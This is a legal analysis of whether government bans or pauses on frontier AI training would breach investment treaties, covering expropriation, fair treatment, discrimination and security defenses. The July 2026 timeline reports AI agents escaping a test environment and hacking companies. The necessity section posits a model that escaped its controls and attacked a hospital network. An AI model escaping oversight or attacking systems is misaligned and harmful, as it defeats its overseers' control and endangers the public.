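The state would have a weak argument if it compared the chips to contaminated food or infected cattle, which governments have long destroyed to protect public health, because a chip can also run a finished model or a weather simulation. If the state could have locked the chips away under inspection or ordered their sale to approved buyers, destroying them would look disproportionate. The state would have a stronger case if the owner had deliberately broken the ban, because international law generally allows a state to confiscate property as a penalty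 for a crime.

Even a justified seizure can become unlawful if it lasts too long. During a smallpox epidemic in Caracas, the police took a carriage belonging to a German named Bischoff because they wrongly believed it had carried infected people. In 1903 an international claims commission held that taking the carriage was a reasonable precaution for which Venezuela owed nothing, but that Venezuela had to pay for keeping it too long. A state that stored chips during an emergency could face a similar claim if it did not return them once the danger passed.

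### When does a temporary pause become an expropriation?

A government might impose a pause instead of a permanent ban. Lightfoot and colleagues explain that tribunals consider how long a measure lasts as well as how severe it is, and that it must be more than "merely ephemeral" to count as expropriation. They doubt that a week-long block on a social media site would qualify.

Past cases do not set a minimum period for a temporary measure to count as expropriation. Canada stopped exports of a toxic waste for about sixteen months, which kept an American waste company, S.D. Myers, out of the market. A tribunal found in 2000 that this had only delayed the company's opportunity and was not an expropriation. In the same year, another tribunal found that Egypt had expropriated two hotels from a British company, Wena, although Wena got them back after about a year. Egypt had allowed a state-owned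 company to seize the hotels by force, while S.D. Myers had kept its property. A pause on training is more like the Canadian measure as long as the owner keeps control of its site.

Even a fairly short pause could do permanent damage to a data center, because chips lose value quickly. If Site B's chips had a useful life of five years, a two-year pause would use up 40% of it. The customer might cancel its lease and the lenders might take over the site before the pause ended. The owner could then argue that its loss was permanent even though the pause was temporary. The state would reply that the owner could have used the chips for inference in the meantime, if the pause allowed it.

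Quinn Emanuel distinguishes a non-discriminatory, evidence-based pause with due process from indefinite limbo after the state has approved a project. A pause would look more permanent if it had no end date, the government renewed it repeatedly, or nobody could meet the conditions for lifting it. Limbo alone may still not amount to expropriation. Windstream won compensation for Ontario's offshore wind moratorium but lost its expropriation claim because its power contract was still formally in force and it had not lost its security deposit.

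Owners also have to decide when to file, because many US agreements set a three-year limit. If a government renewed a six-month pause seven times, Site B would be closed for four years. A tribunal might reject a claim filed in the first year because the pause was only temporary, or one filed at the end because it was too late.

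## Would a training ban be unfair or discriminatory under an investment treaty?

A training ban that applied to everyone, was based on evidence and gave owners time to adapt would probably not breach a treaty's fairness rules. An investor would have a better claim if the government had promised in writing to allow training at its site, or if the ban closed its site while a domestic competitor kept training. Unlike an expropriation claim, these claims do not require the investor to have lost nearly everything. The fund that would lose $800 million when Site A switched to inference has little chance of proving expropriation, but it could still claim that sum as damages for unfair treatment.

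### The broad and narrow forms of fair and equitable treatment

Almost 95% of investment treaties promise fair and equitable treatment (FET), according to Lightfoot and colleagues, but the wording differs. In its broad form, FET is a standalone promise, and the tribunal decides what is fair. Tribunals have found breaches where a state acted arbitrarily, denied due process or defeated an investor's legitimate expectations. The 1992 treaty between the UK and the UAE, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1994), is close to this form. It also forbids "unreasonable, arbitrary or discriminatory measures" that impair an investment. The UK could argue for a narrower reading because the same article of the treaty mentions international law.

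In its narrow form, FET means only the minimum standard that customary international law sets for the treatment of foreigners. States that favor a very low minimum often cite *Neer*, a 1926 decision about Mexico's failure to catch an American's killers, which held that only outrageous conduct breaches the standard. The NAFTA governments adopted the narrow form in a binding interpretation in 2001. The CPTPP and the US agreements with Korea, Singapore and Oman also use it.

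It is disputed how much the narrow form protects investors. In *Windstream v. Canada*, the case over Ontario's offshore wind moratorium, Canada argued that only egregious conduct would breach this standard. The United States told the tribunal that customary international law contains no independent duty to respect legitimate expectations, and it would presumably say the same if a Korean or Singaporean investor sued it over a training ban. The 2016 award, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, went against Canada and did not adopt its test. The tribunal noted that *Neer* had nothing to do with investors and that neither side had offered evidence of what states do in practice, so it looked at earlier NAFTA awards and judged the facts for itself.

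### What counts as a promise?

To claim a legitimate expectation, an investor normally has to show that the state made it a specific promise, that it relied on that promise when it invested, and that the state then broke the promise. According to Quinn Emanuel, tribunals also consider how precise the promise was, whether the official had authority to make it, and whether the state allowed a transition period.

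Most of what governments have said to attract AI investment is too general to meet this test. The European Commission's InvestAI initiative aims to raise €200 billion, and at least 36 American states offer tax incentives for data centers, but neither is a promise to any particular owner that training will stay legal. Incentives can also end quickly. In February 2026 the governor of Illinois announced a two-year suspension of the state's incentives for new data centers, starting that July. A developer that had only planned to apply would have little to complain about compared with one that had signed an agreement.

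Even a signed agreement protects only what it promises. The table projects what Site B's owner could expect from different kinds of assurance.

| What the government gave the owner | What the owner could reasonably expect |
|---|---|
| A minister's speech welcoming AI investment | Very little |
| A tax break open to every data center | The tax break, until the legislature changes it for a good reason |
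| A permit for Site B | To build and run a data center, though not necessarily to train models |
| A ten-year agreement to supply 500 MW | The power, but not a lawful use for it |
| A signed promise that Site B may train models for ten years or receive compensation | To train models or be paid |

A training ban would not break the power agreement, because the grid could still deliver all 500 MW. The owner would have to argue that the government knew the power was for training and had impliedly accepted that use. That argument would be easier to make if the agreement described Site B as a training site, and easier still if the government had required the owner to build one.

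### Spain's renewable-energy subsidies

The Spanish cases are the largest test of how far a general law can create expectations. A 2007 decree guaranteed renewable-energy producers a fixed price for as long as their plants operated. The decree attracted about €13 billion in foreign investment, according to Quinn Emanuel, and in 2008 Spain accounted for roughly half of the world's new solar capacity. The subsidies cost more than the electricity system collected from consumers. Between 2010 and 2014, Spain cut them and then replaced the fixed price with a return set by the government, including for plants already running. Foreign investors brought more than fifty cases under the Energy Charter Treaty, claiming over $10 billion in total, and have won most of those decided.

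Tribunals disagreed about whether the decree was a promise. In *Charanne v. Spain* (2016), which concerned only the early cuts, the tribunal treated the decree as an ordinary law that Spain could amend. It also held that an official brochure, "The sun can be yours", was too vague to rely on. Masdar, the Abu Dhabi company that won €64.5 million, had a stronger basis for its claim because the ministry had confirmed the price in writing for each of its plants.

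Other investors won without a personal promise. In *Eiser v. Spain* (2017), the tribunal awarded €128 million because Spain had replaced the whole system without regard for plants built under the old one. An ICSID committee annulled that award in 2020 over an arbitrator's undisclosed professional ties, not because of its reasoning on fairness. The American company NextEra won one of the largest sums, more than €290 million according to PV Tech's *Spain ordered to pay €290m-plus over subsidy u-turn*. The award in *DCM Energy v. Spain* came in 2025, fifteen years after the first cuts.

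Results in the cases against Italy were more mixed, even though the investors had individual contracts. Italy had promised solar plants fixed prices for twenty years through contracts with the national grid operator, then cut those prices by 17% to 25% for existing plants. Quinn Emanuel counts at least six decisions on the merits, some for investors and some for Italy.

The same principles may apply to data centers, as WilmerHale suggests, but a training ban differs from the Spanish reforms in two ways that favor the state. Spain had set a price, invited people to build plants based on it, and then lowered it to save money. Few governments have guaranteed a data center's income, and preventing a dangerous technology from advancing is a stronger reason to change the rules than reducing a deficit. The closest equivalent to the Spanish reforms would be a government paying a developer to build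 a training site and then banning training.

Changing an industry's rules does not by itself breach an investment treaty, even one as broadly worded as the Energy Charter Treaty. Mealey's *Tribunal Dismisses Wind Power Investors' 353M Euro Claim Against Germany* (2026) reports that a tribunal unanimously rejected a claim by Irish and German investors over new German rules on wind power.

### Windstream and the danger of an unfinished moratorium

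Windstream, an American company, signed a fixed-price power contract in Ontario in August 2010. On 11 February 2011, officials told Windstream by telephone that the province was suspending offshore wind, and they announced it publicly the same day. They said the science was not good enough to decide how far turbines should be from the shore. They also told Windstream that its project was not terminated and would go ahead once studies were complete.

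The tribunal found the breach in Ontario's conduct after the moratorium, not in the moratorium itself. Electricity prices and an approaching election had influenced the decision to impose it, but the scientific concern was genuine, and the tribunal could not find that the other motives predominated. Ontario then dropped many of the planned studies, some for lack of money. It neither wrote the missing rules nor ended the contract, and it left a state power agency to negotiate with Windstream without instructions. By May 2012 nobody would finance the project. The tribunal awarded C$25.2 million, and Global News' *Ontario pays $28-million awarded to wind company over offshore wind moratorium* reports that the province eventually paid C$28.1 million, including legal fees.

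The moratorium continued, and in February 2020 the power agency's successor terminated the contract. Windstream sued again that December and sought up to C$333 million, arguing that Ontario had now completely destroyed its investment. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Windstream Energy LLC USA v The Government of Canada* (2026) records that the new tribunal held both sides to the first award's findings and rejected every claim.

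A government that paused training "until the safety research is done" would take the same risk as Ontario if it then paid for no research. It could reduce the risk by funding the research, publishing the conditions for lifting the pause and settling the contracts it had signed. The second Windstream award suggests that an investor cannot count on being paid again if the pause continues. Windstream had a signed contract with a state agency, which many data center owners lack, so its win is weaker support for an owner who had only a permit.

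### Bear Creek and the missing hearing

Several ministries reviewed Bear Creek's application for almost a year before Peru's president signed the decree for its silver project in November 2007. The company bought the mining rights the next month and spent the following years exploring. When protests against the mine turned violent in 2011, the energy ministry said publicly that revoking the decree would be "completely illegal".

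The government revoked the decree anyway, without asking the company for its side. According to the award in *Bear Creek*, officials were meeting protest leaders on the evening of 23 June when a congressman produced papers that he said showed the company had obtained the decree unlawfully. Officials had drafted the revocation by one or two in the morning. A government witness said ministers approved it without seeing the papers, which Peru later said it had lost.

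The tribunal decided the case as an expropriation and made no finding on FET, but the investor's expectations were part of the test in the treaty's annex. Bear Creek had relied on an express authorization, without which it would not have invested. IISD's *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2018) explains that the company asked for $522 million and received $18.2 million, roughly what it had spent, because it could not show that the unbuilt mine would have made a profit. One arbitrator, Philippe Sands, would have halved the award because the company had failed to win the trust of local communities.

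A government might also ban training after a frightening event and very little debate. If it closed one company's site overnight, on evidence it could not later produce, it would be in much the same position as Peru. An emergency order covering every large site would be easier to defend, particularly if it expired after a few months and owners got a hearing before any renewal.

### Did investors know that a ban might come?

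A state can answer a claim about expectations by showing that the investor knew of the risk. The Dutch courts gave weight to this when they rejected claims over the coal ban. Tribunals look at what an investor could reasonably expect when it invested, and the tribunal in *Frontier Petroleum v. Czech Republic* (2010) said that if an investment was made in stages, each decisive step should be examined separately. If the fund put $5 billion into Site B in 2022 and another $3 billion in 2027, it could reasonably say that a training ban was a remote possibility in 2022. A tribunal would be less sympathetic to that argument for the 2027 investment.

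The warnings have become harder to ignore. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By July 2026 similar concerns were coming from inside the industry:

- On 14 July Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, reported that the push for a data center moratorium was "going mainstream" among House Democrats.
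- On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).
- On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

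In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed that governments be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

None of these texts proposes the ban that would close Site B. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the July letter as a request for help in building tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". Amodei opposes a general pause. An investor who had read all of these texts could foresee delays, inspections and the occasional refusal, but an order to stop all training for good might still surprise it. The texts also mostly express the views of companies and their employees. A government bill or an official consultation would be better evidence that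 a ban was foreseeable.

Some investors would find it harder than others to claim that a training ban surprised them. Qatar's state fund owns part of Anthropic, and MGX has invested in OpenAI. A tribunal would expect both to know what the heads of those companies were saying in public.

The investor's best reply is that governments were asking for the money at the same time. The White House hosted the announcement of Stargate in January 2025, long after the 2023 letter, and the French and UAE governments agreed on their AI campus a month later. An investor could say it sensibly gave more weight to a government's invitation than to an open letter that the government had not acted on. This would answer the charge of recklessness, but the invitation would still not be a promise that the law would stay the same.

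The reply would be much stronger if officials had encouraged an investment while secretly preparing the ban. Something like this happened in Ontario, where officials talked for weeks about abandoning offshore wind without telling Windstream, which was still spending money. The tribunal thought the government could have been more open but did not find a breach on that ground. A tribunal applying the broad form of FET might be more willing to find one.

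### Exempting a joint project

A ban that exempted a joint project would invite a national-treatment claim from the owner of any site left out. The owner would have to identify a domestic investor in like circumstances and show that the state had treated that investor better. Under an approach several NAFTA tribunals have used, the state would then have to connect the difference in treatment to a rational policy that does not favor domestic owners, openly or in practice.

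#### Who is in like circumstances?

A discrimination claim depends heavily on which businesses the tribunal compares with the investor. In *Methanex*, the company wanted the tribunal to compare it with American ethanol producers, which had gained from California's ban. The tribunal instead compared it with American methanol producers, which the ban had hurt just as it had hurt Methanex. In *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2004), by contrast, the tribunal compared an American oil company with exporters of flowers and seafood because the dispute was about tax refunds for exporters.

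For Site B, the obvious comparison is with a domestically owned training site of similar size that the government chose for the joint project. Before the ban, the two sites sold the same service to the same kind of customer. The government would answer that the chosen site now does different work for the state, under guard. It could cite *UPS v. Canada* (2007). The tribunal in that case held that a private courier and the national post office were not in like circumstances for customs purposes, partly because the post office had international duties that the courier did not.

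The result may also depend on how the tribunal counts. Suppose a country has ten large training sites, seven domestic and three foreign-owned. It picks four domestic sites for the project and closes the other three, along with all three foreign sites. The government would say that it closed equal numbers of each. The foreign owners would reply that four of the seven domestic sites stayed open and none of theirs did. In *Pope & Talbot v. Canada* (2001), the tribunal held that a foreign investor does not have to show that foreigners as a group fared worse. Under that approach, comparison with one favored domestic site could be enough, unless the government had a good reason for choosing it.

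Site B's owner also has a weaker discrimination claim if the fund holds only 40% and domestic investors own the rest. The closure would hurt those domestic investors too, so nationality is less likely to explain the choice.

#### What reasons could justify the exemption?

A government could reasonably choose sites that inspectors can monitor continuously, that have strong physical security, or that are large enough to do the work in one place. These reasons would be more convincing if it published the criteria first and let foreign-owned sites apply, and much less convincing if it chose a domestic site that failed some criteria over a foreign-owned site that met them all. A rule that excluded owners for being foreign would discriminate openly, and the government would probably need a security exception to defend it.

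A ban can breach an investment treaty even if it serves a legitimate aim, as Canada's ban on toxic waste exports did in *S.D. Myers*. Canada had stopped the exports largely to protect its own disposal companies. The tribunal accepted that keeping the ability to treat the waste at home was a legitimate aim, but Canada could have achieved it with subsidies or government contracts. Canada had to pay C$6.05 million for breaching national treatment and the minimum standard. A state that wanted a domestic site for its joint project could likewise hire one. It would have more trouble justifying a ban whose real purpose was to move competitors' customers to that site.

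Some treaties give the state another defense by exempting government purchases from national treatment. IISD's *NAFTA tribunal dismisses claims against Canada on green energy Feed-In Tariff program* (2016) reports that this exception defeated some claims in *Mesa Power v. Canada*. The US agreement with Korea and the CPTPP have similar exceptions, but many older BITs do not. A government could argue that renting computing power for the joint project is a purchase. Site B's owner would reply that it is challenging the ban, which is not a purchase. The owner seems to have the better argument if it wants to keep training for private customers, but not if it only wants a place in the project.

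Absorbing domestic AI companies into the joint project would raise the same problem. Suppose the government merges three domestic developers and their data centers into the project and bans everyone else from training models. It could argue that the three companies no longer compete with anyone because they work for the state. That argument would fail if they could still sell the resulting models for their own profit while foreign-owned rivals could not train any.

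If several governments ran the project, a foreign investor might also have a most-favored-nation claim. Suppose the United States exempted a Japanese-owned site because Japan was a partner and closed a Singaporean-owned one because Singapore was not. The Singaporean owner could compare its treatment with the Japanese owner's, even if every American-owned site had closed.

#### Paying some owners and not others

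Compensating some companies for a policy change can lead others to claim discrimination. When Alberta decided to end coal-fired electricity by 2030, it made transition payments to the owners of coal power plants but not to Westmoreland, an American company whose mines supplied coal to such plants. According to Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA*, Westmoreland complained of unfair and discriminatory treatment. According to a journal note on *Westmoreland Mining Holdings LLC v. Government of Canada*, Canada replied that the mines did not qualify because the policy was aimed at emissions from electricity generation. Tribunals dismissed the company's cases for lack of jurisdiction, most recently in December 2024, so whether the payments were discriminatory remains an open question.

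The owner of Plant C, the gas plant that supplies Site B, would be in a position like Westmoreland's if a government compensated data centers but not their suppliers. A government could reasonably compensate the businesses it had ordered to close and leave others to rely on their contracts. It would have a weaker case if it compensated domestic power suppliers but not a foreign one. Germany's Constitutional Court found unequal treatment among the nuclear operators themselves.

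### When does a broken contract break the treaty?

When a state breaks a contract with an investor, the investor ordinarily has to sue under the contract, in whatever court the contract names. An umbrella clause can turn the same breach into a treaty claim. The treaty between the UK and the UAE has a typical one, which requires each state to observe any obligation it has entered into with regard to investments from the other. If the British government had signed an agreement allowing a UAE-owned site to train models until 2035 and then banned training in 2028, the owner could rely on the clause without showing that the ban was unfair.

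Tribunals disagree on whether an umbrella clause, which requires a state to honor its commitments to investors, makes a breach of contract a breach of the treaty. In 2003, the tribunal in a case brought by the Swiss inspection company SGS against Pakistan refused to treat every breach of contract as a treaty breach. The next year, the tribunal in SGS's case against the Philippines accepted that the clause covered contracts, but told SGS to settle the amount owed in the local courts first, because the contract required disputes to go there.

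The wording of the contract would matter as much as the treaty. Many commercial contracts excuse a party when the law changes, and a state that had included such a term might break no promise by passing a ban. Site B's project company would usually have signed the contract, but the foreign fund would bring the claim, and some tribunals have refused to let a shareholder rely on its subsidiary's contract. The state may not have signed the contract either. RTE, the French grid operator, has contracted to supply power to Campus AI, but France could argue that RTE's promises are not the state's. The French treaty's clause is also narrower, since it covers only specific undertakings.

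Many newer agreements have no umbrella clause. The US agreement with Korea lets investors claim for breach of certain written agreements with the national government, mainly on natural resources, public services and infrastructure, so a tax deal with an American county would not count. The CPTPP's members suspended a similar provision when the United States withdrew, so a Japanese owner of a British site would have to bring a claim over a broken contract under the agreement's narrow FET standard.

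Winning an unfair-treatment claim over a broken contract is difficult, because a breach of contract is not automatically unfair treatment. Mexico City abruptly canceled a contract with American and Canadian investors to build a taxi-hailing and payment system. The investors sued under NAFTA, which has no umbrella clause, and lost. Mealey's *Split Tribunal Rejects Taxicab App Developers' Claims Against Mexico* (2026) reports that one arbitrator dissented, calling the cancellation political.

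## Could a state defend the ban on grounds of national security or necessity?

A state could probably defend a training ban on security grounds under recent US trade agreements and the CPTPP, because these let the state itself decide what its security requires. Under many older treaties, it would have to persuade a tribunal that its security requires the ban. Some older treaties have no security exception. Under those, the state could still plead necessity under customary international law, but a ban meant to prevent an uncertain catastrophe would probably not meet the strict conditions.

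A security exception can protect a state against more claims than the police powers principle, which is mainly a defense against claims of expropriation. If the exception applies, it usually also defeats claims of unfair treatment and discrimination.

### Who decides what security requires?

The answer depends on the treaty's wording. The 2008 treaty between the United States and Rwanda has what lawyers call a self-judging clause, which permits measures that a state "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. Germany's treaty with India permits restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for that purpose, so a tribunal decides whether they were necessary. Tribunals review the state's judgment unless the treaty clearly gives the state full discretion, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016) in *Devas v. India*.

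The table shows which kind of clause some of the likeliest claimants would face.

| Treaty | Key words | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| US-Korea | "it considers necessary", with a footnote that binds the tribunal | The host state |
| US agreements with Singapore and Oman; CPTPP | "it considers necessary" | The host state, if it acts in good faith |
| US-Bahrain (in force 2001) | "measures necessary" | Probably the tribunal, though the United States has taken the opposite view |
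| France-UAE (1991) | No exception | The tribunal, under customary law |

The footnote in the US agreement with Korea is the strictest of these. If a state invokes the exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". A Korean company that owned Site B could therefore lose its case as soon as the United States invoked the exception. In *Seda v. Colombia*, American investors sued over a real estate project that Colombia had seized near Medellín. Colombia invoked an exception with the same kind of footnote, and the tribunal dismissed the claims in 2024.

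Without such a footnote, a tribunal would probably still check that the state acted in good faith. Some self-judging clauses also apply only in listed circumstances, such as an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could decide for itself whether such an emergency existed when Russia restricted goods in transit from Ukraine. The CPTPP's exception has no such list, so a Japanese owner of a British site could contest little except the state's good faith.

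### Two tribunals and one Indian decision

In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian company that planned to offer mobile broadband and video. The lease covered 70 MHz of S-band radio spectrum. In February 2011 the Indian cabinet's security committee annulled the deal. It cited the needs of the armed forces and paramilitary police, but also those of railways, public utilities and society in general. Three Mauritian shareholders in Devas sued under India's treaty with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom, another shareholder, sued under the treaty with Germany.

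#### Devas and the 60% apportionment

India's treaty with Mauritius exempts action "directed to the protection of its essential security interests" and does not require the action to be necessary. The tribunal gave India a "wide measure of deference" and held that an investor challenging a security decision bears a heavy burden of proof. By a majority, it accepted that the exception covered reserving spectrum for the armed forces and paramilitaries, but not for train tracking, remote teaching or crop forecasting.

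India had never assigned the spectrum to the military, so the tribunal had to estimate how much of it India could justify taking on security grounds. IISD reports that the majority put the limit at 60% of the spectrum allocated to the investors, which would be 42 of the 70 MHz. India owed no compensation for that part but had expropriated the rest. According to a government statement in Millennium Post's *Devas-Antrix deal*, this limited compensation to 40% of the investment's value. The majority's 60% was a share of the spectrum, although White & Case describes it as the share of the decision that security motivated.

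IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018) reports that the tribunal also found a breach of fair and equitable treatment. The tribunal held that a state cannot invoke security to excuse its earlier breaches. The exception would therefore not excuse a government for misleading investors before it banned training.

#### Deutsche Telekom

The tribunal in the German case rejected India's defense entirely in 2017. Because the treaty in that case required the decision to be necessary, the tribunal asked whether India's main aim was to protect essential security and whether the decision was objectively required for that aim, given the reasonable alternatives. India did not have to prove an emergency or show that it had no other option.

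India still lost, mainly because of what it did with the spectrum. The security committee took it from Devas without reserving it for the military, and ministries then argued for almost four years over whether to use it for satellites or sell it for commercial use. The government also kept another 40 MHz of the same band for commercial operators. Internal documents showed that officials had worried about the low price Devas had paid and the terms of the contract. The senior officials most directly involved did not testify.

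The wording of the two treaties explains much but not all of the difference. The second tribunal had seen parts of documents that may have been redacted for the first. And David Haigh, one of the three arbitrators in the Mauritian case, had dissented because he thought India could not have been protecting its security when it had not decided what the spectrum was for.

A government could also have mixed motives for a training ban. Suppose it closed Site B to prevent a catastrophe, save electricity and protect jobs. Stopping a model that could help someone attack the power grid or make a biological weapon is plausibly an essential security interest, but lowering electricity bills is not. If a tribunal followed *Devas* and attributed 60% of the closure to security, the fund's largest possible claim would fall from $8 billion to $3.2 billion. Under *Deutsche Telekom*, the state could lose the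 defense altogether. A closed building is also harder to divide than a band of spectrum, although a tribunal might ask how many of the site's 500 MW the government needed to shut down.

### The Argentine crisis

Argentina's financial collapse led to the largest group of decisions on security and necessity. In early 2002 the government ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and switched gas tariffs from dollars to pesos, despite having promised them in dollars. The peso soon lost most of its value. American investors sued under a 1991 treaty that permits measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. Tribunals accepted that an economic crisis could qualify but disagreed about whether this one did.

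| Case | Investment | Did the defense succeed? | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | Gas pipelines | No | $133.2 million |
| LG&E (2006) | Gas distribution | Yes, for about 17 months | $57.4 million |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Insurance | Yes, for almost all the measures | $2.8 million |

The *CMS* tribunal thought that the crisis was severe but short of total collapse, that Argentina had other options, and that its own policies had contributed to the problem. The *LG&E* tribunal concluded from the same events that the government had needed to act as it did. Two other tribunals rejected the defense in awards to Enron and Sempra, but ICSID committees annulled both awards in 2010.

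The disagreement was partly about law. The *CMS* tribunal treated the treaty's exception as if it had the same conditions as the customary-law defense of necessity. In 2007 a committee reviewing the award called this an error but could not replace the award on that ground. The tribunals in *Continental Casualty*, *Devas* and *Deutsche Telekom* treated the two defenses separately. Separating them helps states because a treaty exception is usually easier to satisfy than customary necessity.

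Argentina could point to a crisis that had already happened, with riots, soaring unemployment and more than half the population in poverty. A government banning AI training might not be able to do the same, because the ban would come before the harm it was supposed to prevent. If the ban worked, the catastrophe would never occur, and the investor could cite that as evidence that the ban had been unnecessary.

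### Security decisions against technology companies

In *Global Telecom v. Canada*, an Egyptian company challenged Canada's refusal, on national security grounds, to let it convert its non-voting shares in a Canadian mobile operator into voting shares. The tribunal dismissed the company's claims in 2020 and, according to White & Case, showed significant deference to Canada's decision. However, Canada had only stopped the company from gaining control, whereas a training ban would take away a use of the data center that the owner already had.

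#### Huawei v. Sweden

On 20 October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred operators from installing Huawei or ZTE products in the central functions of their 5G networks. Operators that used existing equipment for 5G had until 1 January 2025 to remove the two companies' products from those functions. Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) called Sweden's security concerns vague and unsubstantiated, and alleged unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation. A Swedish appeals court upheld the ban, according to TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*.

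Sweden asked the tribunal to hear its objections separately from the merits. The tribunal refused because the two were intertwined, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden’s Request To Bifurcate Huawei’s 5G Ban Claim* (2023). It heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set deadlines of May 2025 for the last written arguments and June 2025 for submissions on costs. No award appeared to be public by early December 2026.

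The award could be particularly useful to Gulf investors in France. Sweden's 1982 treaty with China appears to have no security exception, and neither does France's treaty with the UAE. If Sweden wins because the tribunal defers to its security judgment anyway, France would have a stronger defense against a claim by MGX over Campus AI.

#### Wingtech and Hikvision

Wingtech's dispute with the Netherlands and Hikvision's with Canada had not publicly reached arbitration when White & Case described them in spring 2026. The Dutch government intervened in Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia in September 2025, alleging that production assets, money and intellectual property were improperly leaving Europe. Court proceedings led to the appointment of an interim chief executive and put most of Nexperia's shares in a trust. Lightfoot and colleagues put Wingtech's threatened claim at $8 billion.

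Canada based its June 2025 order against Hikvision on the risk of espionage and the company's duty under Chinese law to help state security agencies. Hikvision has challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court. Canada's agreement with China has a self-judging security exception, but only for listed circumstances, so Hikvision could argue that none of them existed.

In all three Chinese disputes, the government was largely concerned with who owned or controlled the company. A general training ban would be harder to challenge as discriminatory, but the state would have to show that training itself was dangerous, regardless of who owned the site.

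A state's own courts can also order it to pay compensation for a genuine security measure. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that a Copenhagen court found that the removal of Huawei equipment had gone beyond regulation and ordered Denmark to compensate TDC NET, a Danish network company. This was not a treaty case, but it suggests that the owner of a closed data center might sometimes do better in a local court than before a tribunal.

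### Could a disputed risk of catastrophe meet the test for necessity?

In exceptional circumstances, necessity excuses a state for breaking an international obligation. The conditions are in Article 25 of the rules on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. The state must not have contributed to the situation, and the treaty must not rule the defense out.

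Suppose a government closes Site B because its advisers fear that the next large training run could kill ten million people. Half put the probability at 5%, and half at one in a million.

#### Is the peril grave and imminent?

A catastrophe on that scale would be grave, but it is less clear that it would be imminent. In the leading decision, from 1997, the International Court of Justice considered a dam project on the Danube that Hungary had abandoned because of its possible effects on water and wildlife. The court ruled that the mere possibility of harm was not enough. A distant danger could still count as imminent if the evidence showed that it was certain and inevitable, but Hungary's evidence was too uncertain.

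The commission's commentary is somewhat more favorable to states, because it accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The government could argue that a 5% risk of such a disaster is a clearly established peril. A 5% chance of ten million deaths means 500,000 expected deaths, which would be a very good reason to act. But no tribunal appears to have decided that a huge potential loss can make up for a low or disputed probability. The investor would also rely on the advisers who put the risk at one in a million.

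The government would have a stronger case if it had evidence that a particular model was dangerous. For example, if a model in training at Site B had already escaped its controls and attacked a hospital network, the danger would be much easier to prove than a forecast about future models.

#### Is the ban the only way?

A state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more expensive or less convenient one, and this is probably the hardest condition to meet. Site B's owner would propose inspections, safety tests, a limit on the size of training runs, or a delay until researchers understood the risk better. The state would have to explain why each would fail. For example, it might argue that inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

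A ban in one country also may not remove the danger. If developers could move the same training run abroad, the owner would argue that closing Site B had protected nobody. The state would have a better answer if the other countries with large data centers had adopted the same ban.

#### Did the state contribute to the danger?

Under the commission's commentary, a state loses the necessity defense only if its contribution to the crisis was substantial. Issuing a building permit for Site B would probably not meet that threshold. A government that had subsidized training sites, bought the models and blocked earlier safety rules would have a weaker defense. The tribunals in the Argentine cases disagreed on this condition too. The *CMS* tribunal blamed government policies for part of the crisis, while the *LG&E* tribunal found no proof that the government had contributed to it.

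The other conditions should cause fewer problems. A fund's loss on a data center is unlikely to harm an essential interest of the UAE or Japan, and investment treaties rarely exclude necessity expressly. But the state has to meet every condition, and a permanent ban based on a disputed forecast would probably fail the requirement that the danger be imminent or the requirement that the state have no other option. A short emergency order against a particular training run would have a much better chance.

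### Would the state still have to pay?

If a treaty's security exception applies, the state usually owes nothing. The committee in *CMS* reasoned that the exception suspends the treaty's protections, so there is no breach to compensate. The *Devas* tribunal agreed, even though India had taken the spectrum permanently. On this reasoning, a fund that lost $8 billion at Site B would recover nothing under the treaty.

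Necessity, by contrast, excuses a breach without suspending the treaty. Article 27 of the same rules leaves open whether the state must pay for the losses it caused, and tribunals have disagreed. In *LG&E*, the tribunal left the investors to bear their own losses during the 17 months of crisis. The original *CMS* tribunal thought the state would owe compensation even if its plea succeeded. In *EDF v. Argentina* (2012), the tribunal thought Argentina should at some reasonable point have compensated the investor for harm done during any period of necessity.

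The argument for payment is that a ban protects everyone, so a few owners should not bear its whole cost. But a government might hesitate to act in an emergency if it expected to owe billions of dollars. Paying later, as *EDF* suggests, would partly address that concern, although the government would still know that it had to pay.

The national security and necessity defenses last only as long as the circumstances that justify them. Suppose a government closed a data center for three years and a tribunal accepted the defense for the first 17 months. The state could then owe compensation for the other 19. It would have to keep reviewing the evidence and, once the danger had passed, either reopen the site or start paying.

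### A joint project that continues to train

A joint project would make the defense harder to prove, because the government would be continuing an activity that it had called too dangerous. The government's best answer is that the danger depends on who trains the models and under what safeguards. Governments handle nuclear material that they would not let private companies keep, and they could argue that the most advanced AI should be treated the same way.

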